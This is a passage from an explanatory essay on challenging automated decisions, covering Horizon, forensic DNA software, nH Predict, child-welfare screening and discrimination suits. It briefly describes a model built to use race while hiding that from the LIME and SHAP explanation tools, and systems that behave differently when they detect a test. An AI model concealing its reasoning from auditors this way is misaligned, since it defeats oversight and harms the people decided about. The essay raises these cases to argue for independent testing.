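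The judge held that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not robust and that the robustness of its successor was questionable. He accepted both experts' view that a third version, introduced in 2017, was much better. But he didn't rule on whether bugs had caused any particular claimant's loss. He also didn't take into account 5,000 entries from the log of known errors, because Fujitsu didn't hand them over until two months after the trial ended.

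In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 postmasters, including Misra. Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough* reports that the judges called the prosecutions an "affront to the conscience of the court". They also held that the 39 could not have had fair trials. By insisting that Horizon was reliable, the Post Office had in effect made the accused prove that no money was missing. The court rejected three other appeals because the evidence against those people did not depend on Horizon.

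### Volume 1 of the public inquiry

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and that another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted. An Act of Parliament overturned most of the remaining Post Office convictions in 2024. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's benefits department prosecuted another group of about 100 postmasters with the Post Office's help and has been slow to review their cases, which are still unresolved.

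The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's launch that it could show false losses. It found that senior Post Office employees also knew or should have known, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when Volume 1 of the inquiry's report was published in July 2025. Families attributed 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, considered the link a real possibility but had no medical evidence to confirm it. He also wrote that postmasters or their staff were no doubt at fault for some shortfalls, and that recent evidence had made him less confident about the current version of Horizon.

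Volume 1 mainly concerns the victims and their compensation, so it states what Fujitsu and the Post Office knew without giving the evidence. Williams will set out the evidence in five further volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said he would publish them together and had some months of work left. Before publishing, he must let the people he criticises respond. In mid-November 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still offered only Volume 1. Police are also investigating and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that they need almost twice as many investigators to meet that target.

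### A hidden step in New York's DNA software

In a criminal laboratory, too, the owner of a system may control the evidence. A swab from a gun often contains DNA from several people, and software can estimate whether a suspect was one of them. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting these results if the suspect contributed DNA, divided by the probability if he did not. A ratio of 1,000 supports the claim that he handled the gun, while a ratio below 1 counts against it.

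New York City's medical examiner developed a program of this kind, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The same office tested it, used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases and sent its staff to court to defend it. For about five years, the office resisted defence lawyers' requests to examine the code.

In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to give a defence expert access. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a step that the office had not disclosed. FST normally calculated a ratio for each of several places in a person's DNA and multiplied the ratios together. The undisclosed step left out any place where the variants found were, taken together, very common in the population.

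If three places on the DNA gave ratios of 20, 10 and 0.1, the combined ratio would be their product, 20. Dropping the third, which favours the suspect, would raise it to 200. The office defended the change as a minor correction. In 2019 Jeanna Matthews and colleagues tested the change on 439 samples from the office's own validation study and found that it affected 104 of them. For people whose DNA was not in the sample, it tended to make the results more incriminating.

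Admitting a fault in FST could have cast doubt on hundreds of old cases and on the reputations of the medical examiner's scientists, even though the office did not profit from convictions. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that a trial judge should have examined whether other scientists accepted FST before admitting its results. The program's only developer was also its only user, which the court called "an invitation to bias."

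### TrueAllele and studies by its developer

Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, owns TrueAllele, a commercial program for analysing DNA mixtures. New Jersey prosecutors used it to link Corey Pickett to a handgun and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in 2017. When his lawyers asked for the code, Cybergenetics offered to let their expert look at it, provided he took only handwritten notes and accepted a $1 million penalty if the company's secrets leaked.

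In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the state argued that published validation studies had already shown TrueAllele to be reliable. The New Jersey appeals court pointed out that people connected with the developer had taken part in many of those studies. It required the state to give the defence the code and related documents, under a court order protecting the company's secrets. The court held that the defence needed a real chance to check TrueAllele, but did not find that it was wrong.

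A study by a developer can still be good evidence, especially if it uses samples with known contributors. But the developer chooses which mixtures to include, and may choose ones the program handles well. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the American president said that groups independent of the developers should test these programs. The council considered the programs well supported only for some mixtures of up to three people. A 2021 draft review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable DNA mixture analysis was.

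Courts still disagree about how independent the evidence for a system must be from its developers. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court accepted results from the DNA software TrueAllele, although its code had not been disclosed and its developer had co-written many of the studies of it. In September 2025 a New York trial judge, Timothy Mazzei, admitted DNA results against Rex Heuermann, who was then accused of several murders near Gilgo Beach. Richard Green, a co-founder of the laboratory that produced the results, had helped develop its software, IBDGem. IBDGem's code was already public, and Mazzei had to decide whether enough scientists accepted the method.

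### Choosing a flattering explanation

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that making the owner explain each decision won't prevent these disputes when the owner and the affected person have opposing interests. Engineers looking for a bug in their own model want an accurate explanation, but a bank that expects Ana to use its explanation in a discrimination claim wants one she can't challenge.

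The bank can choose how to explain a decision because a complicated model has no single correct explanation. LIME, SHAP and DiCE, three common tools, explain the same decision in different ways, and each has settings the bank can adjust. SHAP, for example, compares the applicant with a reference group and divides the difference in score among the inputs.

Suppose a lender takes an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, subtracts 10 if she lives in the South district, and approves anyone who scores at least 25. Ana earns $30,000 and lives in South, so she scores 20. The lender can compare her with people in either district who earn $36,000 on average:

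- compared with people in North: income −6, district −10
- compared with people in South: income −6, district 0

Both explanations are correct, because they compare Ana with different averages. The first accounts for the 16 points between her and the average in North, and the second for the 6 points between her and the average in South. But if the district is a proxy for race, the lender will prefer the second, which makes income look like the only reason. The lender could also truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned $5,000 more, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she had lived in North.

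Bordt and colleagues think that outsiders often can't detect this kind of choice. There is good evidence that explanations can mislead in practice. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real people's risk of reoffending by their race, but didn't use race on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create to probe a model. The tools often failed to identify race as the main reason. Honest users can also get conflicting explanations. When Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 said they had come across them.

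A regulator could remove much of the owner's choice by fixing the method, the settings and the reference group in advance. The lender would still choose the model, though, and two equally accurate models can give different reasons for the same refusal. The argument also matters less when the affected person wants practical advice. If Ana only wants to know how to qualify next year, learning that $5,000 more would be enough is useful, provided the lender keeps the same rules.

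The Post Office made a similar choice with Horizon, which was not a machine-learning model, when it relied on management reports instead of the audit data. The reports gave a more flattering account, and the postmaster usually couldn't see the audit data.

An examiner with independent access could run Ana's file through the lender's system, change South to North and see the result change. She could repeat this for thousands of applicants. Bordt and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to test a system's decisions than its explanations, since checking an explanation properly requires much the same access. They say that if society is unwilling to give the owner any discretion, it should forbid opaque models for that purpose and require ones that people can read. In this example, people could read the lender's whole formula in one sentence.

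### Tests that keep the code private

Developers object that their code is a trade secret, that published studies have already validated it, and that outsiders lack the expertise to assess it. The first objection has some merit, because a competitor could copy the code, and a company that expects this may invest less in improving it. But a court can limit who reads the code and punish leaks, as the New Jersey judges proposed.

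Reading code is also slow and may miss faults. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and Cybergenetics estimated that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. A reviewer could save time by focusing on the parts that affect the disputed result, but only if the company also supplied documents explaining how the code is organised.

Much of the testing doesn't require the code. An independent laboratory can mix DNA from known people, send the samples to the program's operator without saying whose DNA they contain, and count how often the program wrongly includes or excludes someone. The samples should resemble real evidence, including mixtures of four or five people if the program handles them, and the laboratory should publish every result. This would answer the objection that developers choose which samples to report.

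Testers can also compare programs written by different teams. In 2021 Sarah Riman and colleagues at NIST ran 428 mixtures of known origin through two programs, STRmix and EuroForMix, and investigated the largest differences between their results. Comparisons on real evidence can show how much the choice of program matters, but not which program is right. In a federal case that William Thompson described in 2023, results from STRmix and TrueAllele both supported the conclusion that a suspect had not contributed DNA. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of that conclusion, while TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million.

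When a developer changes its program, an independent tester should rerun the old samples and compare the results. This could have exposed FST's hidden step without anyone reading the code, because the change affected nearly a quarter of the validation samples. The tester also needs to confirm that the approved version is the one in use. She can check this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program's files that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them.

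A system can also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official laboratory tests, and researchers in West Virginia found much higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road. An examiner of a lending system should therefore mix test files with ordinary applications where the law allows it, or rerun a random sample of real applications.

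Horizon would have been harder to test this way, because many of its bugs appeared only in rare circumstances. If a bug affects one transaction in a million, 100,000 test transactions have less than a 10 per cent chance of triggering it. An independent examiner would also have needed Fujitsu's incident reports, its log of known errors and the record of remote changes, all of which Fujitsu could have disclosed without revealing Horizon's code. The examiner could then have compared a disputed shortfall with the audit data and with the records of banks and other companies whose transactions passed through the branch.

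Outsiders can learn to do this work, as Coyne and Adams did, although they will usually need help from the engineers who built the system. They also need a contract that the owner can't end because it dislikes their findings. Second Sight had the skills to investigate Horizon, but it depended on the Post Office for documents and payment.

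## How far a signal should raise suspicion, and whether reviewers act on it

Most people who dispute an automated decision will never have an expert like Coyne or Adams examine the system for them. At best, an official will review their file. An agency with thousands of refusals and a handful of officials has to choose which files to review, so it needs to know how strongly each signal points to an error.

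### Likelihood ratios

DNA analysts measure the strength of their evidence with a likelihood ratio, and the same measure works for signals of error. For a given signal, the ratio is the share of wrong decisions that show it divided by the share of right decisions that show it. If the ratio is 1, the signal is equally common in both and is useless to a reviewer.

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications and 5 per cent of the refusals are wrong. A document is missing from 60 per cent of the wrongly refused files and 6 per cent of the rightly refused ones, so the likelihood ratio is 10. That makes 300 wrong refusals with a missing document (60 per cent of 500) and 570 right ones (6 per cent of 9,500). If an applicant's file lacks a document, the chance that her refusal was wrong rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent (300 in 870).

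The calculation is shorter in odds, meaning the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error:

odds after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Here the odds of an error rise from 5/95 to 50/95, which is the same 34 per cent probability. Suppose the agency also approved an apparently identical applicant, and that this second signal is three times as common among wrong refusals as among right ones. If the two signals are independent, the odds become 150/95 and the chance of an error is about 61 per cent.

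As with matches to a rare list, most of the refusals that this signal picks out are correct. In this example, an official who opened only the incomplete files would also miss 200 of the 500 wrong refusals, because those 200 have complete files.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues left open how to weigh the harm against the strength of the evidence. A rough rule is to review a decision when the chance of an error, multiplied by the value of correcting it, is greater than the cost of the review. If a review costs $200 and correcting a wrong refusal is worth $1,000, the agency should review a refusal when the chance of an error is above 20 per cent. The refusals with a missing document qualify, but the average refusal doesn't. If a correction is worth $10,000, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, and even the refusals with complete files narrowly qualify. The rule assumes that an official who reviews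 a wrong decision will notice the mistake.

The two shares have to come from cases in which somebody has established whether the decision was right. Small mistakes in the second share can change the result a lot. If the document is missing from 12 per cent of the right refusals instead of 6, the ratio halves and the chance of an error falls from 34 to 21 per cent. Raising the first share from 60 to 66 per cent would only increase the chance to 37 per cent. An agency that studies only complaints will estimate the second share poorly, since people rarely complain about decisions they think are right.

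Within a single system, a conflict of interest has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the operator has the same stake in every refusal. It can still justify starting from a higher chance of error. If 10 per cent of a vendor's refusals are wrong instead of 5 per cent, a missing document raises the chance that a refusal is wrong from 10 to 53 per cent.

### Two signals with one cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent both among the wrong decisions and among the right ones. Suppose the agency's software marks a file "incomplete" when a document is missing and, for the same reason, gives it a low score for data quality. If each signal has a ratio of 10, an official who multiplied them would get a ratio of 100 and an 84 per cent chance of error. But the second signal appears whenever the first does, so it adds no information and the chance is still 34 per cent.

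Signals often overlap only partly. The correct ratio for the second signal is then the one measured among decisions that already show the first. If the second signal appears in 90 per cent of the wrong refusals that lack a document and 60 per cent of the right ones, its ratio is 1.5, and the chance of an error rises from 34 to 44 per cent.

Detroit's police treated a face search and a line-up as separate evidence against Robert Williams, although both relied on the same video. Ten complaints about a lender can likewise amount to one piece of evidence if all ten people read the same newspaper article and assumed it explained their own refusals.

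### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Critics of automated systems probably quote the reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, more than any other signal. Its best-known use is in a lawsuit about nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, and naviHealth manages care for many of the plans' members after they leave hospital.

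In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article for the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, Potter (2026) describes Gene Lokken, whose family began the lawsuit. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family thought he needed more and paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

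The program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy she will get there, how much she is likely to recover, what help she will need afterwards and how likely she is to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went after leaving the facility.

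A forecast of this kind can be accurate on average and still be a bad reason to end someone's care. Suppose half of patients like Lokken need 14 days and the other half need 22. A forecast of 18 days would match the average, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 18 would end coverage four days too early for half of them.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of an 18-day stay is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients.

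UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything, and UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) calls the central allegation false. The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. When a coordinator can't tell whether a patient qualifies, it says, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case individually under Medicare's rules, without relying on the program. It says coordinators use the forecasts to plan for the patient's return home and to help choose when to check whether the patient still qualifies.

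Under the company's account, the forecast could still affect refusals indirectly. If it influences when a coordinator checks a patient, and the coordinator has a target to meet, it can affect which cases reach a doctor and when, even if the doctor never sees it. The public evidence so far doesn't establish how often this happened. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The increase could reflect more errors, or stricter checks on care that people didn't need.

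The lawsuit may not settle whether the patients needed the care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept two claims based on the insurance contract, which promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the remaining question is mainly how the decisions were made. If a program made them, UnitedHealth broke its promise even in cases where a doctor would also have refused the care.

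In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more documents. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that she granted six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request, fully or partly. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the material covers how the company built nH Predict, whether it intended the program to replace doctors, and how much it expected to save by buying naviHealth.

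By August nobody had questioned a witness under oath about the facts. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and required both sides to be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked for proposals on the other deadlines, so the trial may come later.

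### From a reversal rate to an error rate

*UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, an article by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that the company knows nH Predict "has a 90% error rate". The figure is a reversal rate, since the plaintiffs say that about 90 per cent of appeals succeeded. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal.

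If UnitedHealth refused 100,000 requests, those figures would mean 200 appeals, of which 180 succeeded and 20 failed. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800 refusals. If successful appeals count as errors and failed ones as correct refusals, the company made between 180 errors (0.18 per cent), if every unappealed refusal was right, and 99,980 (99.98 per cent), if every one was wrong. The reversal rate is consistent with any error rate in that range.

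People who appeal are not a random sample, so the 90 per cent figure could be too high or too low. As in Michigan, people with good grounds are more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower. But the patients who most need care may be too ill or confused to appeal, and their families may not know how, so the unappealed refusals could include many of the worst mistakes. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* adds that wealthier people find it easier to appeal, and may win corrections they don't deserve.

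A successful appeal against an insurer's refusal doesn't always mean the refusal was an error. The patient's doctor may have sent a missing record, in which case the refusal was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The insurer may also give in because fighting the appeal would cost more than paying the claim. And an appeal can fail because the same wrong rule governs both the original decision and the review.

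HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests, that patients or doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and that more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. If the success rate is taken as 80 per cent, the error rate among all refusals could be anywhere from 9.6 to 97.6 per cent, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

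The appeal rate of 12 per cent is also 60 times the complaint's figure of 0.2 per cent. KFF found a rate below 0.2 per cent for a different kind of insurance, the plans Americans buy on public marketplaces, so the complaint's figure may not describe Medicare Advantage patients.

Federal investigators found an even higher reversal rate for nursing facilities. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, insurers eventually approved about 95 per cent of the refused stays that patients appealed, and 97 per cent of those that naviHealth had handled. The high rate isn't specific to naviHealth, and these figures alone can't show that nH Predict caused it, but they give regulators a strong reason to examine refusals that nobody appealed.

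A random sample can show roughly how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. Suppose independent doctors review 400 of them and find that 40, or 10 per cent, were wrong. The margin of error is about three percentage points. Appealed cases are only 0.2 per cent of the total, so including them, with their 90 per cent error rate, raises the estimate only to 10.2 per cent. The 400 reviews narrow the range of possible error rates from nearly 100 percentage points to about six. The sample would have to include patients who have since died or left the plan, and the reviewers should use only the records that existed when the insurer decided.

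The US health department's inspector general examined a random sample of 250 requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. In a 2022 report, it estimated that 13 per cent of such refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved.

That 13 per cent is far below the 80 per cent of appeals that succeed, which suggests that people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. If the 2023 appeal figures had also applied in 2019, successful appeals would have accounted for 9.6 of the 13 percentage points, and only about 4 per cent of the unappealed refusals would have been wrong. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years and some appeals succeed on new documents. The sample also covered many kinds of care, so the rate for nursing facilities could be much higher.

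### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

Finding an error also depends on the reviewer. Operators often say that a human makes the final decision, but this is a safeguard only if that person can recognise a wrong output and is willing to reject it.

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, for the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

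For some time the program miscalculated some of its inputs, often reading them as zero, so some scores were wrong. The county later discovered and disclosed the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used records of 11,802 calls to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

The workers paid some attention to the program. Before its launch, they sent investigators in 58 per cent of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards in 71 per cent. But they also corrected for some of its mistakes. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had the mandatory label whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than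 12 points too low.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. When the screen wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still sent an investigator 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for all cases with the label. They did not clearly correct inflated scores below the mandatory level. Some of these families might have been investigated anyway, since workers investigated about 45 per cent of all calls, but workers were still better at noticing risk the score had missed than at protecting families from false alarms.

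The true score in this study is the one the program would have given with the right inputs, and it can still be a poor estimate of danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after the investigations. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, and to 15 per cent of the others. This supports the workers' judgment, but the same check isn't possible for calls they closed.

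De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could hear the call and look up the family's correct records in a separate system, so a wrong input to the score would not necessarily mislead them. They had also done the job for years without a score. The study couldn't test these explanations, and it can't show whether people who start the job with the program already in place would do as well.

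### Two scores for one college applicant

Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment took place at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 cycle. The researchers built two models, one trained on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see for each applicant. On a scale of 1 to 10, the two models' scores differed by about one and a half points on average.

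Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of model did not have a large effect, but the margin of error allows for an increase of up to about one percentage point. Because the university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, an increase of that size would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

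The experiment tested predictive multiplicity rather than plainly wrong scores. Every officer saw a score, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without one. The officers may have weighed the score against the essays and recommendation letters and found it unimportant, or they may hardly have looked at it. Ignoring every score would keep an officer from being misled by bad ones, but the officer would also lose any help from good ones.

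### Experts who follow bad advice

Other experiments have found much more deference. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 per cent. They could all see the X-rays, so having independent information wasn't enough to protect them from bad suggestions.

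In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, while the others scored 85 per cent, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Because the comparison group received good advice rather than none, part of the gap may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled.

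Both experiments used test cases, and the participants knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. Because the researchers controlled the errors, the experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the Allegheny study, but they are worse evidence of how professionals behave with a real child or patient. Lee and colleagues also cite Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, who found that people monitoring a program were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

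People who can override a program can also add errors of their own. The Psyche article cites research going back to 1954 in which human review tended to make even simple statistical predictions worse. In Kentucky, judges could depart from bail recommendations based on a risk score, and Alex Albright found that their departures were harsher for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. By contrast, a later study of Allegheny County, also cited by Lee and colleagues, found that workers reduced the racial gap to 9 per cent, from the 20 per cent that the program alone would have produced.

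### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents can get public money towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax agency used a program to pick out applications that might be fraudulent or incorrect. An official was responsible for deciding whether to investigate, but the agency's managers had chosen to give that official as little information as possible. The screen showed only whether the program had flagged the application as suspicious, without any reasons, and the official had no other source to check this against.

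Once an investigation began, an official could look at all the records, but this took a long time, and staff tended to be very critical of people the program had flagged. A small mistake on a form could lead to a demand to repay a year's benefit or more. The wider campaign against fraud affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes or jobs.

The program also used nationality to select people for checks. In July 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh repayment rules also contributed to the scandal, as did a separate anti-fraud team that treated parents as suspects on weak evidence.

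An official who can't check a program's output needs some other reason to doubt it. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater, and John Pollock distinguished two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the program is unreliable in this case. A rebutting defeater is separate evidence that its answer is wrong. Designers can go through the ways a system might fail, as aircraft engineers do, and build in a warning for each.

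The Dutch program could have given officials an undercutting warning when an application was unlike those it had learned from, or when nationality had weighed heavily in the result. The agency could also have rerun each flagged application with only the nationality changed. If the flag disappeared, the official would have had good reason to distrust the original result.

Other records could have provided evidence against the suspicion. In one known fraud, criminals registered people at Dutch addresses where those people did not live. A parent who had lived at the same address and paid tax for years did not fit that pattern. Parents could also have sent a letter from the childcare provider if the agency had asked them at this stage.

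Such evidence can become outdated. Suppose fraudsters usually name a nursery close to the applicant's address, so the program treats a short distance as suspicious. If they learn this and start naming distant nurseries, a short distance becomes a sign of honesty. Until someone retrains the program, it will keep flagging parents who use a nearby nursery.

These design proposals could fail in practice. Each warning takes time to read, and an official who sees 50 a day may stop reading them. Likelihood ratios can help reduce the number, since a warning that is nearly as common among correct flags as among wrong ones isn't worth showing. An official may also learn that the program is unreliable in a case without learning the right answer. She then needs the time and authority to investigate, or a default that doesn't harm the parent.

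In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with a model's help. People who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a big mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in. A short warning that a particular flat was unusual removed that disadvantage.

### Conditions for a useful review

Reviewers need enough time to check each case. HEALTH CARE un-covered mentions a lawsuit alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, refused claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, they can't have compared any patient's records with the coverage rules. An operator can record how long its reviewers keep each file open, and an outsider can ask for the figures.

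Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the program, in a form they can use. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after mistaking it for a military aircraft. The ship had a printed timetable that listed the flight, but the operator, who was checking it in a dark room and had to account for four time zones, missed the entry. A display showed that the plane was climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending, but that display was far from the screen that tracked the plane's path. Allegheny's workers, by contrast, could look up a family's records before deciding.

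The radiologists also had independent information in the X-rays, but they saw the suggestion at the same time. An operator can ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the program's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that steps like this reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, though people liked them less than simpler designs. These steps also take longer, so an operator might reserve them for decisions that could do serious harm.

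Reviewers also need to be free to disagree. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's permission to ignore a mandatory label, but still did so in 34 per cent of cases. A formal power to override is less useful if staff risk discipline for departing from the program's forecasts, as naviHealth's allegedly did. The power can also apply in only one direction. UnitedHealth's care coordinators can approve care without asking a doctor, which should protect patients, but a target for the length of stay would give them a reason not to approve it.

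An operator can test whether its reviewers are catching mistakes by comparing how often they override wrong outputs and right ones. A high override rate alone doesn't show this, because reviewers who reject a third of all outputs at random will reject a third of the correct ones too. In Allegheny, workers overrode 43 per cent of mistaken labels, compared with 34 per cent of all mandatory labels. An operator can get such figures without waiting for an accident by adding closed cases with known errors to its reviewers' training, or by having a second team decide a random sample of files without seeing the program's output.

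## What courts require before a system must be explained

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the affected person may have to go to court. Suppose Ana sues the bank, claiming that its program refused her because she is a woman. She has to make an allegation a judge will take seriously, obtain the bank's records, get her evidence admitted, and persuade the court that she is right.

A woman who was refused a loan needs evidence of an error to obtain the bank records that would show one. If a judge demanded proof before ordering the bank to hand over the records, she would lose because she couldn't see them. But with no requirement at all, anyone refused a loan could make the bank spend months collecting documents.

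### Producing evidence and proving a case

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court. In most civil cases, that means showing that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Suppose Ana shows that the bank refuses women twice as often as men with similar files. That may meet her burden of production, and if the bank says nothing, she will probably win. If the bank replies that debts missing from her comparison explain the gap, the judge has to weigh the two accounts. Ana still has the burden of persuasion, so she loses if they are equally convincing.

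A presumption is a rule that makes a court accept something until someone offers evidence against it. In most American federal civil cases, the other side then has only the burden of production, which is the duty to offer that evidence. A customer facing a presumption that the bank's computer worked could meet this burden with an error log recording a fault on the day of the disputed payment, and the bank would then have to answer. The burden is light for a customer who has the log, but without it, the burden can be as hard to meet as a duty to prove the whole case.

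### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

To start a civil case in an American federal court, a claimant needs plausible allegations rather than evidence. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant broke the law.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, used this rule to sue Workday, which supplies recruitment software to employers. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and had been rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let a revised version go ahead that July.

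One rejection had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Few recruiters read applications at that hour, so it was plausible that software had rejected him, but the timing didn't show why. An employer could lawfully set a program to reject anyone without a required licence, and those rejections would also arrive at night. Lin therefore relied on more than the timing, including the applicant's complete lack of success and his allegations about biased training data.

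Mobley's hundred rejections were a good enough reason to look at the software, but they could not show that it discriminated. If each application had a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of failing every time would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. That is unlikely for any one applicant, but among a million such applicants, about 6,000 would fail every time by luck alone, and those are the people most likely to sue. Mobley's applications may also have shared a weakness that had nothing to do with his race, age or health.

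Mobley then asked the court to let him notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. Four had already come forward. Each said they had sent hundreds of applications and received at least one automated rejection for a job they were qualified to do. Workday argued that Mobley should have to offer more evidence at this stage because the two sides had already exchanged some documents.

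Lin refused to raise the standard of proof as more evidence was exchanged in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She asked how a judge should weigh conflicting evidence after seeing perhaps a fifth of the relevant documents. A rising standard would also reward companies for withholding the most important records or negotiating a longer exchange before the ruling. She let the notices go ahead based on "substantial allegations" and left a stricter test until after the exchange of evidence. This solves part of Ana's problem, because the claimant doesn't have to prove her case before she has had a chance to see the records.

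Workday denies that its software recommends or screens out applicants, and says employers can switch off or ignore its AI features. Lin pointed out that one of these features grades how well an applicant's skills match a job, from "strong" to "low", and that the law can cover software that contributes to a decision even if it doesn't reject anyone by itself.

The rulings in 2026 mostly concerned which laws apply. HR Dive reported that in March Lin held that job applicants can use the federal age-discrimination law to challenge a practice that disproportionately harms older people, even if nobody intended the harm. She also dismissed some of the California claims and one woman's disability claim, with permission to try again. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought commentators had made too much of this order, since a ruling of this kind assumes the allegations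 are true.

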